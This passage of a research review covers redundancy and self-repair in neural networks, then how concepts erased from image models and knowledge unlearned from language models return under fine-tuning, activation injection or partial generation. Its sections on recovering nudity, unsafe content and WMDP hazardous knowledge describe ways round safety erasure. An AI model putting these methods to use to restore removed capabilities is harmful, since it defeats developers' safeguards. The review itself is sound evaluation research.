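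Other models have no established list of backups to test against. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from six families on a different task, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. The heads that CoAx added to the main group accounted for the behavior better than random heads did in all eight models, but they beat the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five. In a further test on several kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the CoAx ranking agreed with a direct measurement of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. CoAx clearly works on the name movers, but the evidence that it finds backups elsewhere is weaker.

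### Overlap without backup in Geneformer

Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, with genes in place of words. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the model, such as one linked to cell division. For each of eight triplets of features, Kendiukhov ablated the features singly, in pairs and all together, using gene activity data from 200 cells, and measured how features in a later layer changed.

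The features' combined effects were smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Pairs had about 74% of the summed effect, and triplets of related features had 59%. Of 5,000 measurements on later features, 94% fell below the sum and seven exceeded it.

Ablating Geneformer features together does less damage than their separate ablations would suggest. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but backup heads produce the opposite pattern. When one part covers for another, removing both does more damage than the separate removals would suggest. The Geneformer result resembles deleting two yeast genes from the same pathway, where the second deletion adds little damage because the first has already disrupted the pathway. The features may carry overlapping information without any of them taking over from another.

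A control also makes it doubtful that the shortfall depends much on the features having related functions. Kendiukhov tested one triplet that mixed features for DNA repair and cell division, and its combined effect was 56% of the sum of the individual effects, about the same as for related features. The later layer may simply respond less to each further ablation.

### How far the comparison with cells holds

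The breakdown of a mutated gene's messenger RNA triggers transcriptional adaptation, which is why the *egfl7* knockdowns did not compensate. Nobody has found a comparable mechanism for detecting damage in a language model, and partial damage is enough to increase the backup heads' effect. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps. With the name movers at full strength, ablating a backup lowered the margin by 0.047 on average. The drop grew to 0.076 with the name movers at half strength and 0.104 with them removed.

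The backup heads behave more like the paralog that RPL22 normally inhibits, since they attend more to a name when the name movers supply less of it. Suppression heads and anti-erasure neurons match the paralog less closely, because they don't take over any function and only stop opposing a contribution that is no longer there.

Rescaling happens whenever the residual stream gets shorter, whether or not anything is damaged, because the final normalization layer then divides by a smaller number. Rushing and Nanda warn that other apparent repair may also be a side effect of ablation, which can put a model into a state that no real text would produce. They advise researchers to avoid setting outputs to zero, or to hold the normalization fixed.

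Gong and colleagues ran that control by fixing the divisor at its normal value. The backup heads kept 81% of the growth in their effect, and the ROC-AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling does not create their response. The control separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the method, as did giving the *egfl7* morpholino to fish that already lacked the working gene.

It is also unclear why a model should have backups, since normal use does not involve ablating its heads. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can work without it.

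### Image models

No published study seems to have demonstrated self-repair in a diffusion model. McGrath and colleagues note that their definitions could be extended to diffusion models by treating the random noise as another input, but they tested only a language model.

Image models can lose some parts with little effect. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) describes zeroing selected channels, the individual numbers in an activation vector, in five recent image models, including FLUX. Zeroing the top-ranked channels sharply degraded the pictures, while zeroing the same number of low-ranked ones had little effect. *Pluggable Pruning with Contiguous Layer Distillation for Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports considerable redundancy among the 60 layers of Qwen-Image, based on tests that removed one, two or three of them. Removing neighboring layers did less damage than removing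 layers further apart.

Neither result establishes self-repair, since removing a part may have little effect either because the part contributes little or because something else replaces it. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to measure how the remaining parts' contributions change. They would also have to check whether later denoising steps compensate, because each step starts from the picture the previous one produced and might correct an error that the ablation caused earlier.

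## How erased concepts return in image models

An erased concept can come back when someone trains the model further, even on pictures that don't show the concept. Pictures of other people cannot teach a model what Jennifer Aniston looks like, so if her face returns after training on them, the information was still in the weights. Researchers have looked for this leftover knowledge by fine-tuning erased models and by testing them without further training. Specially chosen prompts can also bring back many concepts that the plain name no longer produces.

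### Blocked guidance and lower likelihood

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a different group from the designers of MACE, distinguish two ways in which an erasure can work. Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. The probability that a model draws a picture x for the prompt c is a product of two factors:

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

P(x) is the probability of the picture without any prompt, and P(c | x) measures how well the picture fits the prompt. Guidance uses P(c | x) to steer the picture toward the prompt. An erasure can interfere with this steering, so that the concept's name no longer produces it, although the model could still draw it. Lu and colleagues call this guidance-based avoidance, and it resembles a knockdown by CRISPR interference. In destruction-based removal, the erasure lowers P(x) for pictures of the concept, so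 the model becomes unlikely to draw it under any prompt, which is closer to a knockout.

To tell the two apart, they erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with seven methods. These included gradient ascent and two methods new to this comparison, task vectors and STEREO. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model to resist them.

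In one test, the original model carried out the first five or ten of 50 denoising steps, and the model with the concept erased finished the picture. Another test added extra random noise at every step, which lets the picture stray further from its usual path. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept and, in the last column, other concepts.

| Method | Name alone | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Extra noise | Other concepts |
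|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful when the prompt simply names the concept. But when the original model has barely started a picture of the concept, the first four models often finish it, which suggests that they avoid the concept but can still draw it. Gradient ascent looks most like removal, but it also does the most damage to other concepts. This general damage may explain some of its low scores, since a model that draws everything badly will also finish an erased concept, such as a church, badly. It can't be the main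 reason, though, because gradient ascent's accuracy on other concepts is about two-thirds of UCE's, while its score for finishing a picture after five steps is about a fortieth of UCE's.

The extra-noise figures need more caution because Lu and colleagues generated several pictures each time and kept the one that best matched the concept. Extra noise may not be necessary for the concept to return. With a standard sampler that adds an ordinary amount of noise at each step, the concept appeared in 13% of pictures for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x.

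A third test gave the erased model a picture of the concept with the middle missing. The task vector model filled in a recognizable *Starry Night*, although it had resisted most of the other tests. But the scores from this test don't separate the methods well. The classifier scored the whole picture, including the part the model had not drawn, so even gradient ascent reached 62%, against 78% for the original model. CLIP scored only the filled-in part, and by that measure ESD-u restored less than gradient ascent.

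If an edit makes a concept unlikely but leaves guidance working, prompting with its name should keep producing the nearest thing the model can still draw. Models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors did tend to settle on one replacement, whereas models edited with ESD produced varied ones. In the published version of the study, using a small classifier to steer each denoising step towards the concept revealed traces of it even in some models that had withstood the other tests. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods work by avoidance.

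### When the test supplies the answer

All these tests give the model some help, and that help may contain part of the concept. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, found starting noise from which models produce high-quality pictures of concepts that had been erased from them. But the starting noise holds as many numbers as the compressed picture, so a search could encode much of the picture in the noise. *TINA+* (2026) warns that regenerating a concept isn't enough to show that the model retains it, because the picture may have come from a path that normal generation would never take.

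Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, use a much smaller amount of help and keep it the same for every picture. Their audit works on activations:

1. Run the original and the erased model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations, and use it to split both models' activations into features.
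3. Find features that respond strongly to the concept in the original model but only weakly in the erased one.
4. Add the original model's average response on a few dozen of these features to the erased model's activations while it draws new scenes.
5. Repeat the last step with the same values placed on random features, as a control.

The table gives the share of test pictures in which a detector found the concept, for seven of the 13 concepts and four of the six methods.

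| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cat | 100% | 74% | 10% | 76% | 62% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 69% | 18% | 92% | 56% |
| Nudity | 91% | 71% | 48% | 59% | 77% |
| Seurat's style | 84% | 94% | 55% | 78% | 91% |
| Monet's style | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 9% | 3% | 0% | 6% |

Random features almost never had this effect on these models (6% at most), so the choice of features matters. The percentages are somewhat inflated because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing layers and reported the better result for each entry. The detector also counted some pictures that showed only a texture or a part of the object.

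Geneticists would call this audit a rescue experiment, like injecting emilin RNA into zebrafish embryos with *egfl7* knocked down. That rescue showed that the embryos could use the emilin protein, but not that their *egfl7* was working. Similarly, the audit shows that the later parts of an erased model can still turn a "cat" signal into an image of a cat. It doesn't show that the erased model could produce the signal, since the signal comes from the original model, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

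Failing to recover an erased concept is weak evidence that the concept is gone. The audit recovered Van Gogh's style in only 15% of pictures after UCE, but the style reappeared when Lu and colleagues let a UCE model finish a picture after five denoising steps. Recovering Monet's style or Pikachu may likewise require a different or stronger signal.

### Traces in the weights

Erasure also leaves marks in the weights. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) identified the concepts a developer had removed by comparing the erased model with the original, without generating any images. They counted a result as correct only if it included every erased concept and no others. Their results for image models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, were correct at least 94% of the time in every setting they tested, with up to 20 concepts erased at once. For video models,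 the lowest figure was 90%.

A closed-form edit can reveal which concept was erased, because the smallest redirecting edit, (v\* − Wc)cᵀ, has the concept's embedding c as a factor. Like the drug-resistance genes in the yeast deletion collection, this trace shows where someone made a change but not whether any of the old function survives. Finding it also requires the original weights, and anyone who has those can already generate the concept. The trace does reveal the developer's list of things to hide, which could matter if the list contains private individuals who asked for removal.

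### Return under ordinary fine-tuning

After erasing a concept, developers often fine-tune the model again to teach it new subjects or improve its pictures. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this brings erased concepts back, an effect it calls concept resurgence. The study used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of these, SDD resembles ESD. SalUn and SHS select and retrain the weights that matter most for the concept, and EraseDiff balances erasure against preservation during training. The table shows how often the unwanted content appeared before and after fine-tuning.

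| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Cars, ships and birds | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0% | 0 → 10.0% | 19.2 → 99.0% | 54.7 → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3% | 0 → 36.7% | 0.2 → 99.5% | 31.7 → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3% | 0 → 13.3% | 39.9 → 99.9% | 40.3 → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9% | 0 → 10.0% | 83.1 → 91.3% | 84.0 → 87.2% |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5% | 0 → 10.0% | 0 → 35.5% | Model no longer usable |
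| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1% | 10.0 → 26.7% | 4.5 → 3.3% | 27.5 → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4% | 0 → 0% | 2.3 → 3.0% | 64.9 → 67.0% |

ESD and EraseDiff lost nearly all of their effect on the three objects. Some of the smaller changes are small only because the erasure had already failed. SalUn had left the objects in 83% of pictures, and UCE had left unsafe content in 65%. MACE's rise on Iron Man is within its margin of error. The paper describes a modest resurgence for MACE on all four tasks, but MACE's score on objects fell slightly.

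The fine-tuning pictures in *Unstable Unlearning* came from the same domain as the erased concept, although the paper calls them "seemingly unrelated". After erasing 100 celebrities, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities, generated from prompts such as "A portrait of" followed by the name. For Iron Man they used other fictional characters, including Gandalf and Daffy Duck, and for unsafe content they used harmless prompts from the same collection. The object experiments come closest to testing unrelated material, since trout, bees and roses have little in common with cars and ships. The researchers did not fine-tune the celebrity-erased model on landscapes, for example, so the celebrity results don't show how different the pictures can be from the erased concept and still bring it back.

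The results show that the faces were still in the weights, since none of the new training pictures contained an erased celebrity. The models recovered the erased faces, whereas compensatory evolution offsets the harm of losing a gene without restoring it. A closer genetic comparison is a silenced gene that becomes active again.

Erased concepts can return quickly. After MACE erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to start bringing them back, while the main experiments used 1,000 steps. Erasing more concepts at once made the return stronger for ESD but not noticeably for the other methods. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuning raised the celebrity score from 29% to 93% in the model erased with ESD, but the score stayed below 0.5% in the one erased with UCE.

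Fine-tuned models also sometimes generated an erased object when the prompt named a different one, such as a car in response to "airplane". This happened with four of the seven methods, but in fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts.

### From near to distant concepts

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) varied how closely the fine-tuning images resembled the erased concept. For each erased concept, they had a language model list ten others, from close relatives to nearly unrelated things. The list for "golf ball" began with golf club and golf tee, went on to tennis ball and frisbee, and ended with yoga mat and piano keyboard. They generated 50 pictures of each, telling the image generator to leave out golf balls, and used a classifier to discard any that still contained one. They then fine-tuned the model from which golf balls had been erased on one concept after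 another.

The table shows how often a classifier recognized a golf ball when the prompt asked for one. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 98% before any erasure.

| Method | After erasure | After 4 concepts | After 7 concepts | After 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0% | 34% | 53% | 54% |
| SalUn | 0% | 35% | 53% | 46% |
| MACE | 0% | 11% | 15% | 15% |
| UCE | 1% | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Receler | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |

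If training on closely related concepts caused most of the erased concept's return, the score should have risen most while the model was learning those concepts. This is hard to check because the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* contradicts itself about the order of the ten concepts, putting the nearest first in one description and the most distant first in another. The sequence also confounds distance with the total amount of training. George and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which they started from the same erased model each time, fine-tuned it on a single concept, and counted the rounds of training needed to revive the erased one.

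The criterion for revival can miss the clear return of an erased concept. It requires both a classifier score of at least 30% and a CLIP score within 0.02 of the original model's. After MACE had erased nudity, fine-tuning raised the classifier score from 16% to 70%, but the CLIP score hardly moved, so this doesn't count as a revival. The same is true of Receler, the most stable method for golf balls, even though its classifier score for nudity rose from 0% to 61%.

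### Why results on UCE differ

UCE's erasure held up almost perfectly in the celebrity test of Suriyakumar and colleagues, but Liu and Zhang (2025) report in *Erased or Dormant?* that fine-tuning can largely reverse it. They erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model to draw each one again. One procedure uses DreamBooth, a standard technique for teaching an image model a new subject from a few pictures. The other reverses ESD's training target so that training pushes the model towards the concept.

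| Experiment with UCE | New training material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 celebrities (Suriyakumar and colleagues) | Other celebrities | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Golf ball (George and colleagues) | Related and distant objects | 1% | 11% |
| Brad Pitt (George and colleagues) | Other concepts | 4% | 24% |
| Van Gogh's style (George and colleagues) | Other styles | 31% | 53% |
| Ten objects, reversed ESD (Liu and Zhang) | The erased object | 11.2% | 48.8% |
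| Ten objects, DreamBooth (Liu and Zhang) | The erased object | 11.2% | 58.3% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how completely the concept was first erased. UCE never fully removed Van Gogh's style, so the style's later rise started above zero. The result also depends on how a developer uses UCE. George and colleagues redirected "golf ball" to "outdoor activity" and got golf balls in 1% of pictures, while the UCE model in *Erased or Dormant?* still drew them 68.5% of the time before any further training.

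The training material probably explains most of the rest. UCE edits only what a name contributes to the picture. Training on pictures of other celebrities does little to change what "Brad Pitt" contributes, so the name stays disconnected. When the training pictures show the erased object itself, gradient descent can link a prompt to it directly, and the layers that draw it are still there. Those intact layers would also explain why UCE models were the best at finishing pictures that the original model had started. On this reading, UCE is stable under ordinary fine-tuning even though it removes very little.

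Suriyakumar and colleagues similarly suggest that UCE's erasure lasts because UCE maps the name directly to a broader concept such as "a person", whereas MACE relies on training to suppress the name. They ruled out the simpler explanation that the later fine-tuning had missed the layers UCE edits, since the celebrity score stayed at or below 0.4% even when they fine-tuned only those cross-attention layers. They have not tested their own explanation, and it doesn't account for the rise to 24% for Brad Pitt.

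Liu and Zhang's results are weaker evidence of leftover knowledge than they appear, because DreamBooth is designed to teach models new concepts and may have taught the erased ones again. After DreamBooth, the UCE model drew a recognizable chain saw in 98.5% of pictures, while the original model did so in only 77%. For an ESD model, the similarity score for Rembrandt's style rose to 0.87, compared with 0.19 for the original model. Restoring old knowledge can't explain a score so far above the original.

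The paper is inconsistent about where the reversed ESD procedure gets its training target. In the formula, the target comes from the original model, so training would reintroduce what the erased model had lost. Elsewhere, the paper says the signal comes from the erased model. With this procedure, the average score after ESD rose from 0.5% to 76.7%, slightly above the original 74.9%.

These experiments lack a control like the one for the *egfl7* morpholino. A researcher would train a model from scratch without any images of churches, give it the same fine-tuning as the erased model, and compare how fast the two learn to draw a church. If the erased model learned much faster, the difference would measure what the erasure had left behind. Both of Liu and Zhang's procedures took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card, which may mean that some of the concept remained, but there is no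 such comparison to test this.

### A linear model of resurgence

Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a theory, based on a diffusion model simple enough to analyze exactly. It predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy picture by a single matrix W. The picture and the error are

xₜ = √α x₀ + √(1 − α) ε

L = average of ‖Wxₜ − ε‖²

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Let C be the set of directions that represent the erased concept, and let P_C be the projection onto C. Perfect erasure means P_C W = 0, so the model's noise prediction has no part along C. Let S be the space spanned by the gradients from the fine-tuning examples, with projection P_S. The theory says that the part of the gradient that lies in C has at least a certain size:

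‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2√(1 − α) · √γ, where γ = λ_min(P_S P_C P_S)

λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, which here measures the overlap between C and the direction in S that overlaps least with C. The paper concludes from this bound that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the two spaces overlap at all.

The bound doesn't prove that. Suppose that S contains two directions, one inside C and one at right angles to it. Within S, the matrix P_S P_C P_S has eigenvalues 1 and 0. Because the smallest is 0, the bound shows only that the gradient is at least zero, although half of S lies inside the erased concept. The same happens whenever S contains a direction at right angles to C, which it must if it has more dimensions than C. It usually will if the fine-tuning pictures are varied and the concept occupies only a few directions. Taken literally, the definition is even weaker, because P_S P_C P_S also has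 an eigenvalue of 0 for every direction outside S.

The gradient can be calculated exactly instead, with a formula that one of the paper's own lemmas nearly reaches. Let Σₜ be the average of xₜxₜᵀ. Then

∇L = 2(WΣₜ − √(1 − α) I)

and since P_C W = 0,

P_C ∇L = −2√(1 − α) P_C

This is nonzero whenever there is noise and doesn't depend on the fine-tuning pictures. In the linear model, then, fine-tuning on any pictures changes the weights along C, whether or not the pictures overlap with the concept.

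But the concept doesn't necessarily return when those weights change. Suppose α = 0.5 and the original training pictures varied with variance 1 in a single erased direction. The best weight for that direction was √0.5 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5) = 0.71, and erasure sets it to 0. Fine-tuning on pictures with no content in that direction changes the best weight to √0.5 / 0.5 = 1.41, at which the model treats everything in that direction as noise and removes it. Training moves the weight from 0 past 0.71 towards 1.41, so the model might recover the concept for a while and then lose it again.

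Setting the weight to 0 is also an unrealistic way to represent erasure. The model then predicts no noise along the erased direction, so it would leave static there, whereas real erased models produce a clean image of something else. The gradient arises because the model can no longer remove noise in that direction, so it is unrelated to the concept.

A second bound, on the size of the resulting change in the weights, is the first bound divided by αλ_C + (1 − α), where λ_C is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures along C. The reasoning is that the error curves only gently in directions where the pictures vary little, so reaching the minimum takes a large step even when the gradient is small. The proof covers a single step of the best possible size, and the bound is sound in that case. The paper states it for any update within C, where it can fail because a low learning rate can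 make the change arbitrarily small. The second bound also contains γ, so it becomes zero in the same cases as the first.

Suriyakumar and colleagues present the linear analysis as a starting point and leave open whether it extends to real networks. The analysis also represents every successful erasure by the same condition, P_C W = 0, so it can't explain why the same kind of fine-tuning brought back the celebrities that ESD had erased but not those that UCE had erased.

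## How unlearned knowledge returns in language models

Researchers can read the weights of a two-layer network directly, so they can see what a particular unlearning method leaves there, which the linear model of resurgence can't show. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, compared three unlearning methods on such networks and found that two of them left the stored concept almost unchanged.

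### A network small enough to read

The networks learned to recognize logical formulas such as

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)

Each bracket is a clause, and the network should output yes when every variable in at least one clause is true. After training, some neurons have large weights on the variables of a particular clause and push the output towards yes. Others respond to stray variables and push it towards no. Kodama and colleagues treat each clause as a concept and can locate it in the weights.

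The researchers removed clauses by gradient ascent, by subtracting a task vector, and by distillation, which trained a new network from random weights to imitate the original on examples of the other clauses. They chose settings at which a network stopped recognizing the target clause but still recognized the rest.

They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 rounds and recorded when it again recognized the target in 80% of test cases. The table covers formulas whose clauses share no variables. The distance compares the weights of the yes neurons before and after unlearning. It is 0 if the weights have the same pattern and 1 if the patterns are unrelated.

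| Method | Distance from the original | Fine-tuned on the target clause | Fine-tuned on other clauses | Fine-tuned on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 rounds | 37 rounds, but 54% never recovered | 9 rounds |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 rounds | 14 rounds, but 17% never recovered | 10 rounds |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 rounds | Never recovered | Never recovered |

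Gradient ascent and task vectors left the pattern almost unchanged, although the distance measure ignores the overall size of the weights, so it would not detect a uniform weakening. A small shift was enough to stop the network from recognizing the clause, and training on other clauses often reversed that shift. Networks recovered more easily when the clauses shared variables. In that case, only 17% of the gradient ascent networks failed to recover, and all the task vector networks recovered, typically within six rounds.

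The distilled networks come close to the control that the image experiments lacked, because they never trained on the target clause. They needed 17 rounds to learn it from examples, compared with 7 and 10 for the other two methods, so the knowledge those methods left behind saved roughly half the rounds. But the distilled networks never learned the target when its examples were mixed with others. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new encoding of the other clauses doesn't easily accommodate another one. Some of the extra rounds may therefore reflect this difficulty rather than missing knowledge.

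The 80% criterion also counts only correct yes answers, so a network that had become more likely to answer yes to any question could pass. This tendency probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the distilled networks had the same fine-tuning on other clauses and didn't pass.

Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of removal: suppressed behavior, a weakened representation, and true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to one retrained without the data. Gradient ascent and task vectors barely got past suppressing behavior here.

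Kodama and colleagues also tested whether recovery reverses the erasure or changes the weights at random. For each neuron and clause, they measured how much of the change during fine-tuning lay along the line between the erased and the original weights. After task vector erasure and fine-tuning on other clauses, the average share was 96–100%, far above the 30–40% or so expected from a random change in vectors of only four to eight numbers. Symmetry may explain part of this result. The variables in a clause play interchangeable roles, so almost any training would tend to raise or lower their weights together, which puts the erasure and the recovery on the same line. The measurement is therefore good evidence against random drift, but weaker evidence that the network specifically tends to return to its old encoding.

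### Where a pruned concept goes

Pruning deletes parts of a model, unlike gradient ascent and task vectors, which delete nothing and so always leave something to return to. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) to label names in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they respond to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the labelling task.

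Ablating the concept of place names cut DistilBERT's F1 score, where 1 is perfect labelling, from 0.94 to 0.03. Two rounds of retraining brought it back to 0.92. The concept also partly moved to an earlier layer, as the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, rose from 14% to 20%.

The evidence for this shift is weaker in the other two models. For DistilGPT2 before pruning, the paper gives two figures for the share of these neurons in the last layer, 26% in one table and 7% in another. After pruning and retraining, the share was 8%, so the concept hardly moved if the 7% figure is correct. In GPT-2, the last layer's share rose from 1% to 11%.

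To see which neurons took over, Lo and colleagues compared the words that activated each neuron most before pruning and after retraining. Before pruning, one neuron in DistilBERT responded most to "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two rounds it responded to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight to a mixture including "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". The DistilBERT neurons that responded most to place names after retraining tended to have responded to similar words before pruning. Lo and colleagues describe such neurons as "primed" for relearning, but caution that the exact relationship is unclear. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar meanings whether or not they came to respond to place names.

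A primed neuron resembles a paralog in that both are related to the original part, have a partly overlapping role, and take over when the original is gone. But a paralog can do this without new mutations, while these neurons changed only through further training. That training used labelled place names, so the neurons could have relearned the concept from the labels, and their takeover doesn't show that any knowledge of it survived the pruning.

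The primed neurons may not have changed function. Lo and colleagues measure responsiveness by rank, so once the top half is pruned, some of the remaining neurons must rank highly even if they respond exactly as before. A double knockout would give the comparison with paralogs some support if pruning the primed neurons along with the original ones slowed relearning more than pruning equally active neurons that represent other concepts.

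The ranking is also doubtful for DistilGPT2, because the highly ranked neurons were not the ones the task most depended on. Pruning the model's supposed place-name neurons lowered the F1 score from 0.43 to 0.39, while pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.44 to 0.22.

### Telling recovery from fresh learning

Relearning speed can measure leftover knowledge, but only with a suitable model for comparison. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on one language and then another, imitating children adopted abroad. Models that had lost German, their first language, later relearned it faster than models whose first language was English learned it. Swapping early layers with those of a comparison model reduced this advantage most, so the early layers seem to hold much of the leftover knowledge.

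Training a large language model twice for the sake of a comparison is usually too expensive. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by testing the model on facts that the retraining doesn't teach. Their standard for removal is strict. Suppose a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from chance. In information theory this means

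I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, the amount that one reveals about the other. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on a random four-fifths of the facts.
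4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If the held-out facts come back, the information must have been in the weights, because the retraining texts didn't contain it. Deeb and Roger summarize the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. They applied RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers to Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The facts came from a list of dated events, from MMLU and from the hazardous-knowledge questions of *The WMDP Benchmark*, after removing questions that overlapped. When unlearning cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on retained material, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and each of these three sources.

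That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options gives 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, or 83% of the original lead over guessing, and random guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31%. Even so, most of the knowledge remained. Stronger unlearning didn't help much either. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back the held-out dates.

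They also checked the test using invented people with random birthdays. They trained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays on four-fifths of them, and it scored at most 31% on the rest, which is close to guessing. Learning some of the birthdays therefore reveals little about the others. Next, they taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, which left the knowledge in place. Accuracy fell to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%, so the test can detect hidden knowledge when it is present.

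Birthdays that a model had learned by ordinary fine-tuning were the exception. Their recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce, after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, though it stayed high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one set of such facts. However, models also learn about the invented authors in benchmarks like TOFU by fine-tuning, so unlearning may look more thorough there than it would on knowledge from the original training.

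A low recovery rate doesn't prove that a method removed the facts. If the method instead hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also can't measure the loss of a general ability such as programming, because nobody can divide programming into independent facts.

### Return under harmless fine-tuning

The held-out test retrains the model on facts it was supposed to forget, but knowledge can also return when the new training material contains none of them. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had a model memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn it. They then fine-tuned the model on general facts about the main characters, without any sentences from the excerpt. Given the first half of a passage, the model reproduced the rest much more closely than it had after unlearning,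 especially if the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO.

How easily knowledge returns depends on how the model unlearned it. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Harry Potter text that never mentioned Hermione Granger. When the unlearning had been brief, her name came back in more than 70% of tests. Longer unlearning made her name harder to bring back. Knowledge returned more readily if the unlearning had changed only small LoRA adapters. After unlearning with RMU, the model could again choose correct answers from a list, but they could not get it to complete sentences about the unlearned subject.

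Hu and colleagues also tested a case in which they could control how closely two pieces of knowledge were linked. They trained a model to memorize long strings of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared one, three, five or seven times, and then made it unlearn the strings. Next, they fine-tuned it on the strings up to and including "Anthony", so "Mark" never followed. After the longest fine-tuning, the model completed the pair in 100% of tests if it had originally appeared seven times, 97% for five, 23% for three and 0% for one. Fine-tuning on English women's names instead brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and fine-tuning on gibberish did so in 9%. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" also brought it back in only 9%, so the name alone had little effect.

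Topic is the obvious explanation for why some texts work better than others. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the sentences matters more. They used TOFU and unlearned ten invented authors. The questions they hoped would stay unanswerable asked for an author's full name, given a birthplace and a date. They then fine-tuned the model on one of two sets:

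- Other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born.
- The same kind of full-name question, but about different authors.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored nothing, even though they contained the forgotten names. The full-name questions about strangers quickly brought those names back without containing them.

To measure similarity of form, Yoon and colleagues count the single-character edits d that turn one text into another:

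similarity = 1 − d / length of the longer text

The full-name questions about strangers scored 0.45 against the target questions, while the others scored 0.23. The unlearned model's gradients on the full-name questions were also much closer in direction to its gradients on the target questions than were its gradients on the other questions.

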